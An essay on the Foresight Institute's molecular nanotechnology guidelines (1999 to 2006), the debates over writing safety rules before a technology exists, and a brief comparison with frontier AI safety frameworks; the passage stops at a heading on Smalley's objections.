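# Writing safety rules for a technology that does not yet exist: the Foresight nanotechnology guidelines and frontier AI safety frameworks

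## What the Foresight guidelines are and what they lacked

The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology are voluntary safety rules for machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Twelve people began drafting them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, when nobody had built such a machine. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit educational organisation in Palo Alto, published the first public version in June 2000, and revisions continued until April 2006. The guidelines never became binding on any developer. They are an example of pre-emptive rules, which are written before the technology or capability they cover exists. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have written such rules since 2023 for abilities that their models might acquire later.

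### Molecular nanotechnology and the fear of replicators

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is the proposed ability to build large products with every atom or molecule placed by design. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2023) contrasts MNT with what he calls bulk technology, which handles atoms and molecules in large groups and has been used from the first flint chips to today's silicon chips.

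A chemist sets the temperature, pressure and acidity of a vessel so that vast numbers of molecules collide and some of them turn into the wanted product. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk at Stanford University in January 2000, Neil Jacobstein described an alternative, the molecular assembler. This positioning device would act like a set of "hands" and put each molecular part exactly where the engineer wants it. Jacobstein was chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research foundation, and became the main author of the guidelines.

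Supporters of the idea argued that it was possible because living cells already contain machines of molecular size. Enzymes make and break the bonds between molecules, and ribosomes build proteins from instructions stored in DNA. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, calls these natural machines a kind of "existence proof". The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that the principles of physics do not forbid moving things atom by atom, and by the early 1990s researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms. The proof from cells is only partial, because cells work with proteins and other substances that life can handle, while the hoped-for assemblers would also work with diamond and heavy metals. Jacobstein told his Stanford audience that the three-dimensional, atom-by-atom capability "is not here today", and that researchers in an informal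 poll expected it some time between 2010 and 2020.

The plan included self-copying because a single assembler is so small that it would take far too long to make anything a person could use. Drexler, whom Reynolds quotes, thought a million movements a second would be slow for an assembler's arm. But at that speed, placing one carbon atom per movement, a single arm would need about 1.6 billion years to lay down one gram of carbon. If the assembler first copied itself, and every assembler then did the same, forty rounds of doubling would produce about a trillion arms, which together could lay down the gram in about thirteen hours.

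Outside a factory, the same doubling would be a disaster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who warned in a 1972 lecture that unwise use of self-reproducing machines would quickly lead to ecological ruin. In 1986 Drexler warned more specifically that artificial "bacteria" that were tougher than real ones and could feed on almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the gray goo problem, but Freitas and Merkle prefer "global ecophagy", which means the eating of the living world.

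A replicator is a machine that can make copies of itself. The kind people fear is autonomous, meaning that it carries both the fabrication machinery and the instructions for building another like itself. If it can also find fuel and materials in nature, its makers cannot cut off its supplies or switch it off. Most of the technical safeguards that the Monterey group chose work by withholding something the machine needs to copy itself. For example, a machine that must receive its instructions by radio, or that runs on a fuel not found in nature, stops copying itself when its makers stop providing the instructions or fuel.

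### From Monterey to version 6

Drexler had discussed possible safeguards in 1986, and members of the Foresight Institute, which he founded that year, continued to debate regulation through the 1990s. On 19–21 February 1999 the institute and Jacobstein's foundation sponsored the workshop in Monterey. The participants included Drexler, Jacobstein, the institute's president Christine Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. The other seven were James Bennett, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. According to Reynolds, the group came from the scientific, defence, environmental and legal communities. Several members were leading advocates of the technology, and the guidelines reflect a wish to see MNT built soon and by responsible people.

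Jacobstein openly said that one of his motives was fear that a government would notice a risk and regulate by reflex, without understanding it. He wanted researchers to regulate themselves first, as biologists working with recombinant DNA had done in the 1970s.

The history of the text comes mostly from its main author, Jacobstein. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), version 6 of the guidelines, he recounts that the group planned to review the draft among themselves, take it to wider Foresight meetings during 1999 and then put it on the web for comment. Jacobstein led discussions in May and November of that year. In between, Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress, so the text was not secret, but an article in *Wired* magazine appeared before the participants had settled whether it was ready for wide publication.

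The writer was Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnological machines share a dangerous ability to replicate themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He expected the breakthrough to assemblers within twenty years. He had also reread *Engines of Creation* and found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive.

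Foresight invited Joy to a workshop session in May 2000, where he discussed version 3.6 with the group and suggested, among other things, an insurance requirement for developers. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, reviewed the text critically in the same period, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. Version 3.7 went on the web in June. The order of events suggests that the article helped settle the argument about readiness, though Jacobstein does not write that it did. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), a press release of 14 June, presented the text as the first public version and described the full development of nanotechnology as "still decades away", a longer wait than Jacobstein had suggested at Stanford five months earlier. The institute considered the delay an advantage because it left time to discuss what further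 rules and means of enforcement would be appropriate.

Jacobstein presented the next major version, version 4, four years later, at a Foresight conference in Washington in September 2004. He had recast the rules as scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. The authors now also held that molecular manufacturing could do without self-copying machines. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued this in a paper, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced in June. Version 5 followed in October 2005 and version 6 in April 2006, with a new central term, "productive nanosystems", for molecular-scale machinery that makes other things and need not copy itself.

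Version 6 was probably the last. The institute's website still hosted it in 2024, marked as a draft, and no later version is known.

### The three parts of version 3.7

The June 2000 text begins with an essay on the benefits and dangers of MNT, followed by three lists of rules that run from the general to the technical.

The eight principles concern society at large. They cover professional conduct, access to products, liability, international misuse, ecology and the quality of any future regulation. Under one of them, the law must constrain accidental and deliberate misuse of MNT through liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution.

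Seven development principles cover how people should build the technology. The best known directly addresses the gray goo problem: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

Six design guidelines concern the devices themselves. One is that any self-replicating device carrying a full description of its own manufacture should store that description in encrypted form. The reasoning comes from biology. A small copying error in an unencrypted description may produce a slightly different machine that still works and copies itself, so evolution can begin. Suitable encryption prevents this because a small error scrambles the whole description, and the faulty copy builds nothing.

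In the version that the Foresight Institute published, the clause on built-in safety mechanisms, such as artificial fuels, broadcast controls and termination dates, appears in both the principles and the design guidelines. When Freitas and Merkle reprinted the rules in 2004, they kept it only in the design guidelines.

### An addressee, enforcement and a technical target

Rules normally govern a particular person or organisation, but the Monterey group wrote for nearly everybody: people who work in the field, developers, companies, regulators, governments and the global community of nations. None of these was building a replicator, and none had agreed to follow the guidelines. The group hoped that organisations sponsoring MNT research would endorse and adopt the text, and in June 2000 Zyvex, an early nanotechnology firm, became the first corporate supporter. Its backing is weaker evidence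 of outside support because two of its senior scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped to prepare the guidelines. Jacobstein conceded in version 6 that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult".

Under one development principle, access to molecular manufacturing capability should be limited, whenever possible, to responsible actors that have agreed to use the guidelines. This works if someone already has the capability, accepts the guidelines and can refuse to share it with others, but no one was in that position in 2000. Reynolds, who attended the workshop, called the text "more like guidelines for formulating regulations than regulations themselves". On that reading, the guidelines were meant for a regulator, which did not yet exist either.

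The guidelines also did not provide for enforcement. They are soft law, a term for codes, guidelines and voluntary commitments that courts and regulators do not directly enforce. The guidelines state that they would eventually have to become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework, and they list what future versions might use: laboratory certification, random inspections, peer pressure, insurance requirements, and stiff legal and economic penalties. Version 6, six years later, repeats the list almost word for word. Joy had proposed an insurance requirement, but the three lists of rules in version 3.7 only suggest insurance discounts for developers who certify compliance. Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, went further than the guidelines and wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to demand a pledge of adherence before paying for advanced work, but neither he nor the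 Foresight Institute could make them do so. The scorecards in version 4 were a small improvement because an organisation could now at least grade itself, but the institute stated in the same text that precise scoring was not necessary, and nobody else was responsible for checking the scores.

The hardest thing to supply was a clear technical description of the technology or device that the rules were supposed to make safe. Version 3.7 defines MNT as the ability to program matter with molecular precision and scale it up to products of any size. A laboratory could not use that definition to work out which rules applied to its equipment. The drafters wrote that molecular manufacturing and nanotechnology were "not one thing, but rather a spectrum of technologies, with radically different risk profiles". They used the terms "artificial replicator" and "self-replicating device" but did not define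 a replicator until version 4. Even then, the word covered a very wide range of machines, and Jacobstein reports that Freitas and Merkle counted 137 separate design properties for them.

The feasibility of the central device, the self-replicating assembler, was also open to dispute. The first question in Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, the abstract of a later conference talk, is whether the guidelines were justified in asserting that such assemblers are theoretically feasible. People outside the Foresight circle had trouble defining terms too. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* describes three years of work at the International Organization for Standardization that had not yet produced a ratified definition of "nanotechnology".

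These gaps arose because the guidelines covered a machine nobody had built, not through oversight. The drafters could not give its specifications, and without specifications it is hard to say who is building such a machine, let alone inspect the builders. Reynolds called the guidelines "only a start".

The closest present-day comparison is the frontier AI safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for and manage severe risks from its most capable AI models. Such a policy typically describes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and promises stricter safeguards if a model reaches them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has said that its policy addresses risks not present at the time of writing, and the Monterey group could have said the same of its guidelines. But a company writes its framework for itself and already has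 models to test against the thresholds, whereas the Monterey group had no device to examine and no developer to bind. The two are most alike on enforcement, because a company can change the rules it sets for itself.

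## Deciding whether it is too early to write rules

The Monterey group wrote rules for a machine that the Foresight Institute itself placed decades away. A group writing later would have known far more about the machine and could have named the firms building it, but those firms might have had products to sell and little patience for new restrictions. Anyone considering a pre-emptive rule has to weigh the disadvantage of knowing little now against the risk of meeting more resistance later. Scholars of technology had been arguing about how to do this for about twenty years before the workshop.

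### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge of the University of Aston, is the usual starting point. It describes what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because other technologies, businesses and habits grow up around the new technology and have to change with it. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up.

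Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of Collingridge's work, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his advice. He advised policymakers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, rather than to predict better. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and making experts less dogmatic. A system made of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones.

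By this test the Foresight guidelines were easy to correct, because they were a document that the group could revise, and it did so repeatedly until 2006. But somebody has to notice a mistake before correcting it, and without a replicator no experiment could show that a clause was wrong. The largest change, the move away from self-copying machines in 2004, followed a theoretical paper. The best reason for not waiting is that the accident the rules were meant to prevent might be impossible to correct. If Drexler was right that escaped replicators could destroy the biosphere in days, nobody would have time to learn from the first failure.

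The dilemma also fits MNT imperfectly. Collingridge assumed that somebody is already developing a young technology, so its course can be influenced. In 1999 nobody was developing a replicator, so the drafters had the usual early ignorance about the technology but lacked much of the usual early control over it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, and finds that it is real but seldom disabling. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand, and regulators can limit the pollutant without understanding the process. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse because the feared accidents are rare and have complex causes. But a few competent organisations run these systems, and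 engineers can build in several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to the next. The article counts both as successes, although Collingridge had treated nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. It finds that risks are hardest to manage when the cause of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined set of capabilities.

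Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Biologists already knew how self-copying organisms spread and evolve, and the rule about encrypting a replicator's instructions depends on that knowledge. But MNT as a whole was an extremely diffuse subject for regulation, and the drafters called it a spectrum with very different risks. This suggests that they had better grounds for writing early rules about self-copying than about MNT in general.

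According to the same article, regulation usually lags behind innovation and then catches up, which counts as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Regulators had decades to respond to exhaust fumes, but they would have almost no time to respond to the gray goo scenario, if it is possible at all.

### Building capacity instead of drafting rules

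During the 2000s, a group of American researchers proposed anticipatory governance, a way of acting early without having to know what is coming. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) named its three parts as foresight, engagement and integration. The political scientist David Guston, who co-wrote that paper, defined the idea in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging knowledge-based technologies "while such management is still possible". He kept almost the same definition in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014).

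Guston argues that anticipation is different from prediction. He traces the word "anticipation" to Latin roots that mean taking possession beforehand, and connects it with "capacity" and "capability". A plan based on a prediction depends on one particular future coming about. In *Anticipatory Governance in Practice?*, a study of nanotechnology policy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Conley (2013) points out that people usually can't predict a technology's course except over the shortest time scales. She quotes Guston's earlier description of anticipation as "building the capacity to respond to unpredicted and unpredictable risks".

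Guston and his colleagues had money to try this out. A 2003 act of Congress required American nanotechnology research to take account of its effects on society, and the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, then invited bids for a centre to study those effects. It had considered spending about $13 million on one centre but divided the work between two universities. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010.

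For foresight, the centre's staff drew on the scientific literature to write short scenes of possible nanotechnologies. Researchers in the relevant field removed the technical errors, and the centre then gave the scenes to classes and other groups to discuss. It also ran three scenario workshops. One was with a laboratory that wanted to build a table-top device to detect disease from a little blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result. Another was about turning sunlight into liquid fuel, and in the third the staff imagined futures for anticipatory governance itself. In every case the participants compared several plausible futures without trying to choose the correct one.

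Engagement meant bringing researchers and the public together. The most ambitious attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, where groups of lay people in six places across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston concludes that ordinary citizens can make discerning judgments about an emerging technology, though he accepts that critics had reasonable concerns about the online part of the forum and the demands on participants. The centre also held smaller monthly science cafés in Phoenix, where a natural scientist and a social scientist opened a discussion for 40 to 50 people.

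Integration took place in the laboratory. One project trained ten doctoral students to work alongside scientists and engineers in twenty linked studies across North America, Europe and East Asia. The students were supposed to observe the scientists and also intervene, by discussing the social side of decisions with them as they worked. According to Guston, the scientists became more aware of their own choices and in some cases changed their practice. He adds that the three capacities work only in combination, which he calls "ensemble-ization". For example, the public needs scenarios to discuss, and laboratory researchers need to hear which values the discussion brought out.

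These are a centre's accounts of its own projects, and they describe modest changes in the work of willing partners. They still show how much the approach differs from drafting rules for one imagined machine. A rule about replicators is worth little if a replicator is never built, but a scientist who has learned to ask who might be harmed can ask the same about a blood test or a solar fuel. The imagined machine can also change while the drafters are still writing, as it did between the first and last versions of the Foresight guidelines.

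Guston counts codes of conduct, along with licences, liability, treaties and testing, among the many options between the two extremes he calls "doing" and "banning". A group with the right capacities could write a code when it had something definite to write about. The drawback is that having these capacities does not by itself put any prohibition in place. They are also expensive to maintain, and the dozen people at Monterey could not have paid for a research centre.

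In his 2014 article, Guston answers three groups of sceptics. Some thought nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, some thought the public knew too little about it to contribute, and others believed that social scientists who worked so closely with laboratories would become complicit in the laboratories' overconfidence. He concedes that the approach may not be a complete solution. The first objection applies at least as strongly to the Foresight guidelines, because writing rules for a technology requires a clearer idea of what it is than discussing it does.

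### The dispute over speculative ethics

Other scholars thought that imagined machines were already getting too much attention. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known case in *If and Then* (2007), which describes arguments that begin with "if" some remote technology proves possible and continue with a "then" that demands action now. The writer ends up treating a doubtful possibility as an approaching event without giving a reason to believe in it. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

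Nordmann thinks arguments for preparing for a future technology often confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. One of his examples is molecular manufacturing. Some of its supporters said that if it could be achieved within 20 to 50 years, society had to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise its economies. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, applied Nordmann's criticism to molecular nanotechnology by name. The argument that living cells are an "existence proof" for the technology is open to the same criticism.

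He contrasts this with global warming. In that case, he observes, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann's other main complaint is that people waste ethical concern, which he considers "a scarce resource", on incredible futures. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) note, for example, that ethicists had written a good deal about devices that might one day read thoughts but had mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even their personalities. The editors of a book on nanoethics had suggested that raising a few irrelevant worries does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the value of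 whatever else the same people could have worked on. They want more "reality checks" on predictions, and note that few institutions have any incentive to carry them out.

They also observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, and that the debate made their promises more credible. This is awkward for the Monterey group, which included several leading advocates of MNT, because rules against runaway replicators imply that replicators are a serious prospect.

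The objection also reached policymakers. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) reported on a three-year project funded by the European Commission. One of its ten lessons for public policy was to "move away from speculative debate". The report is not independent support for Nordmann and Rip, because both took part in the project.

The complaint about logic applies to the Foresight guidelines only in part, because a rule can stay conditional. The ban on replicators that can copy themselves in nature involves no forecast, and would be just as sensible if nobody ever built one. The claim that someone should write the rule now does need a forecast. The complaint about attention is also weaker here than in Nordmann's other cases, since writing the guidelines directly took only a three-day workshop and some years of part-time revision by a few people. The larger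 burden may have fallen on others. Nordmann and Rip warn that worries about the most futuristic visions can cast a shadow over all current work in the field, and most of that work had nothing to do with replicators.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called speculation a red herring and said that ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, whether it concerns the present or the distant future. If a possible outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning favours preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. She also thought a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. Philosophers have always used invented cases to test principles, and she counted these as speculation too.

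Nordmann accepted the value of thought experiments but denied that they are the same as the speculation he criticises. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he argues that a philosopher who uses a thought experiment knows that its premise is contrary to fact, whereas the people he criticises use futuristic premises to prepare for real events. That distinction is fair, but it does not refute Roache's point about severe outcomes. A householder who buys fire insurance is preparing for a real event while knowing that it will probably never happen.

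In *Nanotechnology*, a report for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, the philosopher Ronald Sandler (2009) rejects the related claim that it is too soon to tell what the issues are. Sandler says this misconception comes from looking only at the technology. Much of the trouble a new technology causes depends on the society that receives it, and people can already study that society. Unequal access to technology, weak protection of information and poor oversight of biodefence research were all known problems in 2009. Sandler concludes that people can identify many of the issues early and can often act on them immediately.

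His argument supports the broad Foresight principles on liability, access and international misuse more than it supports the design guidelines. The principles concern institutions that existed in 2000, so a lawyer could have assessed them without knowing how a replicator works. The design guidelines concern how the machine works inside, and knowing the social context does not help anyone write them.

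*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing, defends speculation on the further ground that it can bring out values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed. The encryption rule is an example, since its drafters had to imagine how a replicator might evolve.

Computing is also a hard case for Nordmann's argument. In 2007 he criticized, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating a lack of certainty as equal odds, and described the subject as something that "remains incredible". But Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility, and a possibility can deserve thought without being as likely as not. Sixteen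 years later, AI companies were publishing safety frameworks for models they were already building. This does not prove that speculation is usually worthwhile, since molecular manufacturing, another of Nordmann's examples, has not arrived. But a reader in 2007 who dismissed every future that seemed incredible would have dismissed intelligent machines along with molecular manufacturing.

In his later paper, Nordmann explains how people can prepare without imagining the future. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and pilots rehearse an engine failure in a thunderstorm. They can do this because versions of these events have already happened in the world as it is. Nordmann argues that a world transformed by a new technology is different because its inhabitants will have changed too, and that it is paternalistic to judge their technologies by today's values.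 Guston had already complained of an "ethical ostrich" that hides from the future and so may help perpetuate present injustices.

Guston and Nordmann agree on more than this exchange suggests. Both reject prediction and want institutions that can cope with surprise, but they disagree about whether scenarios of possible futures help to build them. The charge of paternalism is weak in the case of replicators, because it is hard to imagine people's values changing so that they would accept the loss of the biosphere. Nordmann's remark about precedent is more useful. No replicator has ever escaped, but organisms have often spread where nobody wanted them, and a group that drew on those cases would be preparing much as his firefighters do.

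### Lewis's argument that nobody was waiting

James Lewis (2009) raised a more practical objection in an article on what nanotechnologists could learn from Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA. The Foresight guidelines cite that meeting as a precedent for self-regulation, but Lewis thought the comparison failed. The biologists already had the technology and needed to show that it could be used safely and that the people using it could be trusted to regulate themselves. Self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal that most scientists doubted, and Lewis expected it to remain decades away. He wrote that none of the work needed over "the next decade or so" was "awaiting guidelines" on how to stop replicators from escaping.

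Lewis also thought the drafters had concentrated on the wrong danger, the escaped replicator, which he called a red herring. He quoted a 2006 comment by Martine Rothblatt that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-replication, although the drafters seemed to regard it as unnecessary and unlikely. He thought attention to the copying machinery distracted people from harder questions about the intelligence that would control such systems.

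Lewis and the Foresight Institute therefore agreed about the timing. The institute had welcomed the delay, but Lewis took it to mean that the rules had no present use. More than a decade later, no laboratory is known to have needed them.

His argument shows that waiting would have held up no research, but not that waiting would have been safe. A rule that isn't urgent can still be useful if people need years to agree on it, or if the first builders are unlikely to stop and negotiate. But people who write rules early need some assurance that the rules will still be remembered when the technology arrives, and no organisation had the duty of keeping the Foresight guidelines current. Their last known version was three years old when Lewis wrote.

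### An example with numbers

Much of this disagreement is about four quantities, which can be multiplied to give a rough value for a pre-emptive rule:

value = chance the technology arrives × chance the rule fits it × added chance that developers comply × loss avoided

"Added" means that care developers would have taken anyway does not count as a benefit of the rule. The figures in the table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for MNT. The loss is in arbitrary units.

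| | Write early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the technology arrives | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance the rule fits it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Added chance that developers comply | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Loss avoided | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Value | 600 | 400 |

Waiting makes the rule much more likely to fit, because the people writing it can look at the real machine. But it also makes compliance less likely, by Collingridge's reasoning that developers resist change once they have spent money on a design and formed habits around it. With these numbers, the loss of compliance matters more, so it is better to write the rule early.

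The chance of arrival and the size of the loss are the same in both columns, so they affect how much a rule is worth but not which choice is better. Someone who thinks replicators are a hundred times less likely should value both options a hundred times less, but should still prefer to write early. The better choice depends on fit and compliance. Waiting becomes better if an early rule's chance of fitting falls below 0.2, or if the added compliance from a late rule rises above 0.0075. Lewis argues that researchers who aren't building anything yet have no way to comply with a rule, and may have forgotten it by the time it applies to them. If that cuts the added compliance from an early rule from 0.02 to 0.01, early writing is worth 300 and waiting is better.

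The table's value for waiting also holds only if those who wait finish the rule in time. If they have an even chance of finishing it before the first dangerous machine exists, the value falls to 200. The speed of the feared accident is therefore a reason to write early.

Drafting costs favor waiting. A group that writes rules early pays for drafting whether or not the technology arrives, while a group that waits pays only if it arrives, which has a one in ten chance in this example. If drafting costs 300 units, writing early is worth 300 units after costs and waiting is worth 370. The two options are worth the same if drafting costs about 222 units.

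A rule that does not fit can also do harm, by blocking a safe design or by reassuring people about an unsafe one. Suppose such a rule does 4,000 units of harm if the technology arrives. The early rule has a 0.7 chance of not fitting, so its expected harm is 0.1 × 0.7 × 4,000 = 280. The late rule's expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 4,000 = 80. Both options are then worth 320, and waiting is better if the harm is greater than 4,000 units.

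Nordmann's complaint is about attention, so it also matters how the early replicator rule compares with a rule for a problem that already exists. Suppose the same people could instead write a rule on the toxicity of nanoparticles, which are already in use, so the chance of arrival is 1. With a 0.8 chance of fitting, an added compliance of 0.02 and a loss of 50,000 units, that rule is worth 800. It is worth more than the early replicator rule even though the loss is a twentieth of the size. Writing about replicators early can therefore be better than writing about them late, but still a worse use of the year than writing about nanoparticles.

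A group can also write a rule early and revise it later. If the developers who accepted the first version also accepted the revision, the rule would be as likely to fit as one written late and would get as much compliance as one written early. The result would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 1,600. This figure is optimistic because developers may agree to a vague rule and then object when it becomes specific. Still, the option to revise explains why the Monterey group could reasonably publish a draft it expected to replace.

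The real numbers are unknown. Collingridge thought that people who make decisions about young technologies act in ignorance and cannot assign reliable odds. Nobody could have said in 2000 whether a voluntary code would change the behaviour of one future developer in fifty or one in five hundred, yet the lower compliance rate reduces the value of writing rules early from 600 to 60. A large enough loss can make up for any small factor, so arguments about catastrophe easily seem to justify almost any precaution.

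If the technology never arrives, the rule describes the wrong machine, or no developer behaves differently because of it, the rule's expected benefit is zero, however terrible the loss it was meant to prevent, and drafting it still takes work. For the Foresight guidelines, compliance was the factor closest to zero, since even Zyvex, their first corporate supporter, had no replicator to make safe.

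## Describing a technology that has not been built

The Foresight guidelines had to describe a technology that did not yet exist, and the description changed several times. In 2000 the guidelines mainly addressed machines that copy themselves. By 2006 Jacobstein was writing that manufacturers would not need such machines, and he had added advice about powders that companies already sold.

### From replicators to productive nanosystems

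Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's guidelines covers molecular nanotechnology in general, but its technical rules are mostly about self-replication. Nine of its 21 clauses mention replication, evolution or mutation. For instance, replication systems should generate audit trails, and developers should discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. The suggested safety mechanisms suit a small free-standing device. Designers could give it an expiry date, or route its control signals so that no part works on its own. The guidelines contain no design rules for a factory that does not copy itself, or for a material that does nothing by itself.

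In version 4, which the Foresight Institute published in 2004, Jacobstein separated MNT from existing products such as the nanoparticles in sunblock. He wrote that toxicologists should study those materials soon, but that their safety was a different matter from the safety of MNT. Self-replicating machines had previously been the expected design, but the new scorecards, which had 27 items, treated them as an exception. One item called for designers of molecular manufacturing systems to use no such machines. Another allowed them in "approved and controlled circumstances", and two more required that any people did build depend on something their operators supplied and be unable to evolve.

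The definition of a replicator in version 4 covers only machines that contain both the fabrication machinery and the instructions. One of the group's favourite safeguards was to send a machine its instructions by radio. The definition excludes such a machine, even though it can make many copies of itself while the transmitter is on. Yet the scorecards give "externally supplied information" as an example of something a self-replicating machine might depend on.

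Jacobstein removed the contradiction in version 6. He kept the definition almost unchanged but applied it to "autonomous replicators", and he treated non-autonomous replicating systems separately. He also set out how the risks differ:

- Nanoscale materials, such as carbon nanotubes, may be toxic if people inhale them or absorb them through the skin.
- Productive nanosystems, which make other things, are dangerous mainly because of what people might make with them, such as large quantities of cheap weapons.
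- Non-autonomous replicating systems could be very safe in responsible hands, but a sophisticated group of terrorists might turn them into autonomous ones.
- Autonomous replicators could spread in the natural environment. Manufacturing does not require them at any stage.

Version 6 was more permissive than version 4 in one respect. In 2004 Jacobstein wrote that the responsible path used no self-replicating components, but in 2006 he excluded only autonomous replicators. He thought non-autonomous ones might be useful in medicine and environmental monitoring, and even as an artificial "immune system" against hostile machines.

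### The factory that replaced the replicator

The main reason for the change was "Safe exponential manufacturing", the 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler. "Exponential" refers to production systems that can rapidly increase their own capacity. Early proposals relied on tiny self-copying machines for this growth, but Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory could achieve it without them.

The smallest machines in such a factory join molecules into blocks. Larger machines join the blocks into bigger blocks, and so on up to products that a person can pick up. Merkle had described this layout, called convergent assembly, in 1997. Each machine does one job and gets its power, parts and instructions from the rest of the factory. In versions 4 and 6, Jacobstein wrote that a machine pulled out of the system would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

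The factory as a whole can still make parts for another factory, so the number of factories can double repeatedly. But somebody has to supply each new factory with power and raw material. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) asked readers to picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer.

The paper's central claim, quoted by Freitas (2006) in *Molecular Manufacturing*, is that manufacturing systems need no ability to move about, use natural resources or "undergo incremental mutation". Phoenix and Drexler thought someone could build a runaway replicator "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments should prohibit it. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and more attractive to investors.

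The definitions do not fit the new desktop factory well. If the factory can build another like it and its computer stores the complete design, it contains both fabrication machinery and instructions. It therefore counts as a self-replicating machine under version 4 and as an autonomous replicator under version 6. It is harmless in the relevant sense because it cannot move or feed itself, but neither definition mentions those abilities.

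Freitas had come closer in 2000, when he proposed an international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made of nonbiological hardware. A forager finds its own materials in the environment, which is what makes gray goo frightening. He exempted purely biological organisms, which existing guidelines covered, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which he also quotes, listed five things that gray goo would need in one small package. The desktop factory has two of them, fabrication and a complete set of blueprints with computers to read them. It lacks mobility, a protective shell, and a metabolism that turns random chemicals into feedstock.

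Drexler wrote in 2004 that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier, and his 1992 book *Nanosystems* described desktop-scale factories. If his account is right, the Monterey group aimed many of its rules at a machine that the field's leading theorist, who was present, had already moved away from. Drexler regretted not having described the factories sooner, because he thought this would have displaced the public image of swarming "nanobugs".

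The rules about replicators can still be defended because, as Freitas points out, somebody may build a machine even if it is inefficient and unnecessary. He compares replicators to computer viruses, which have no commercial use for most of the people who release them. A ban on replicators that operate in the wild makes sense on either view of manufacturing. The detailed advice on how to design a replicator is harder to defend, since the responsible engineers who would follow it were now expected to build something else.

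### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

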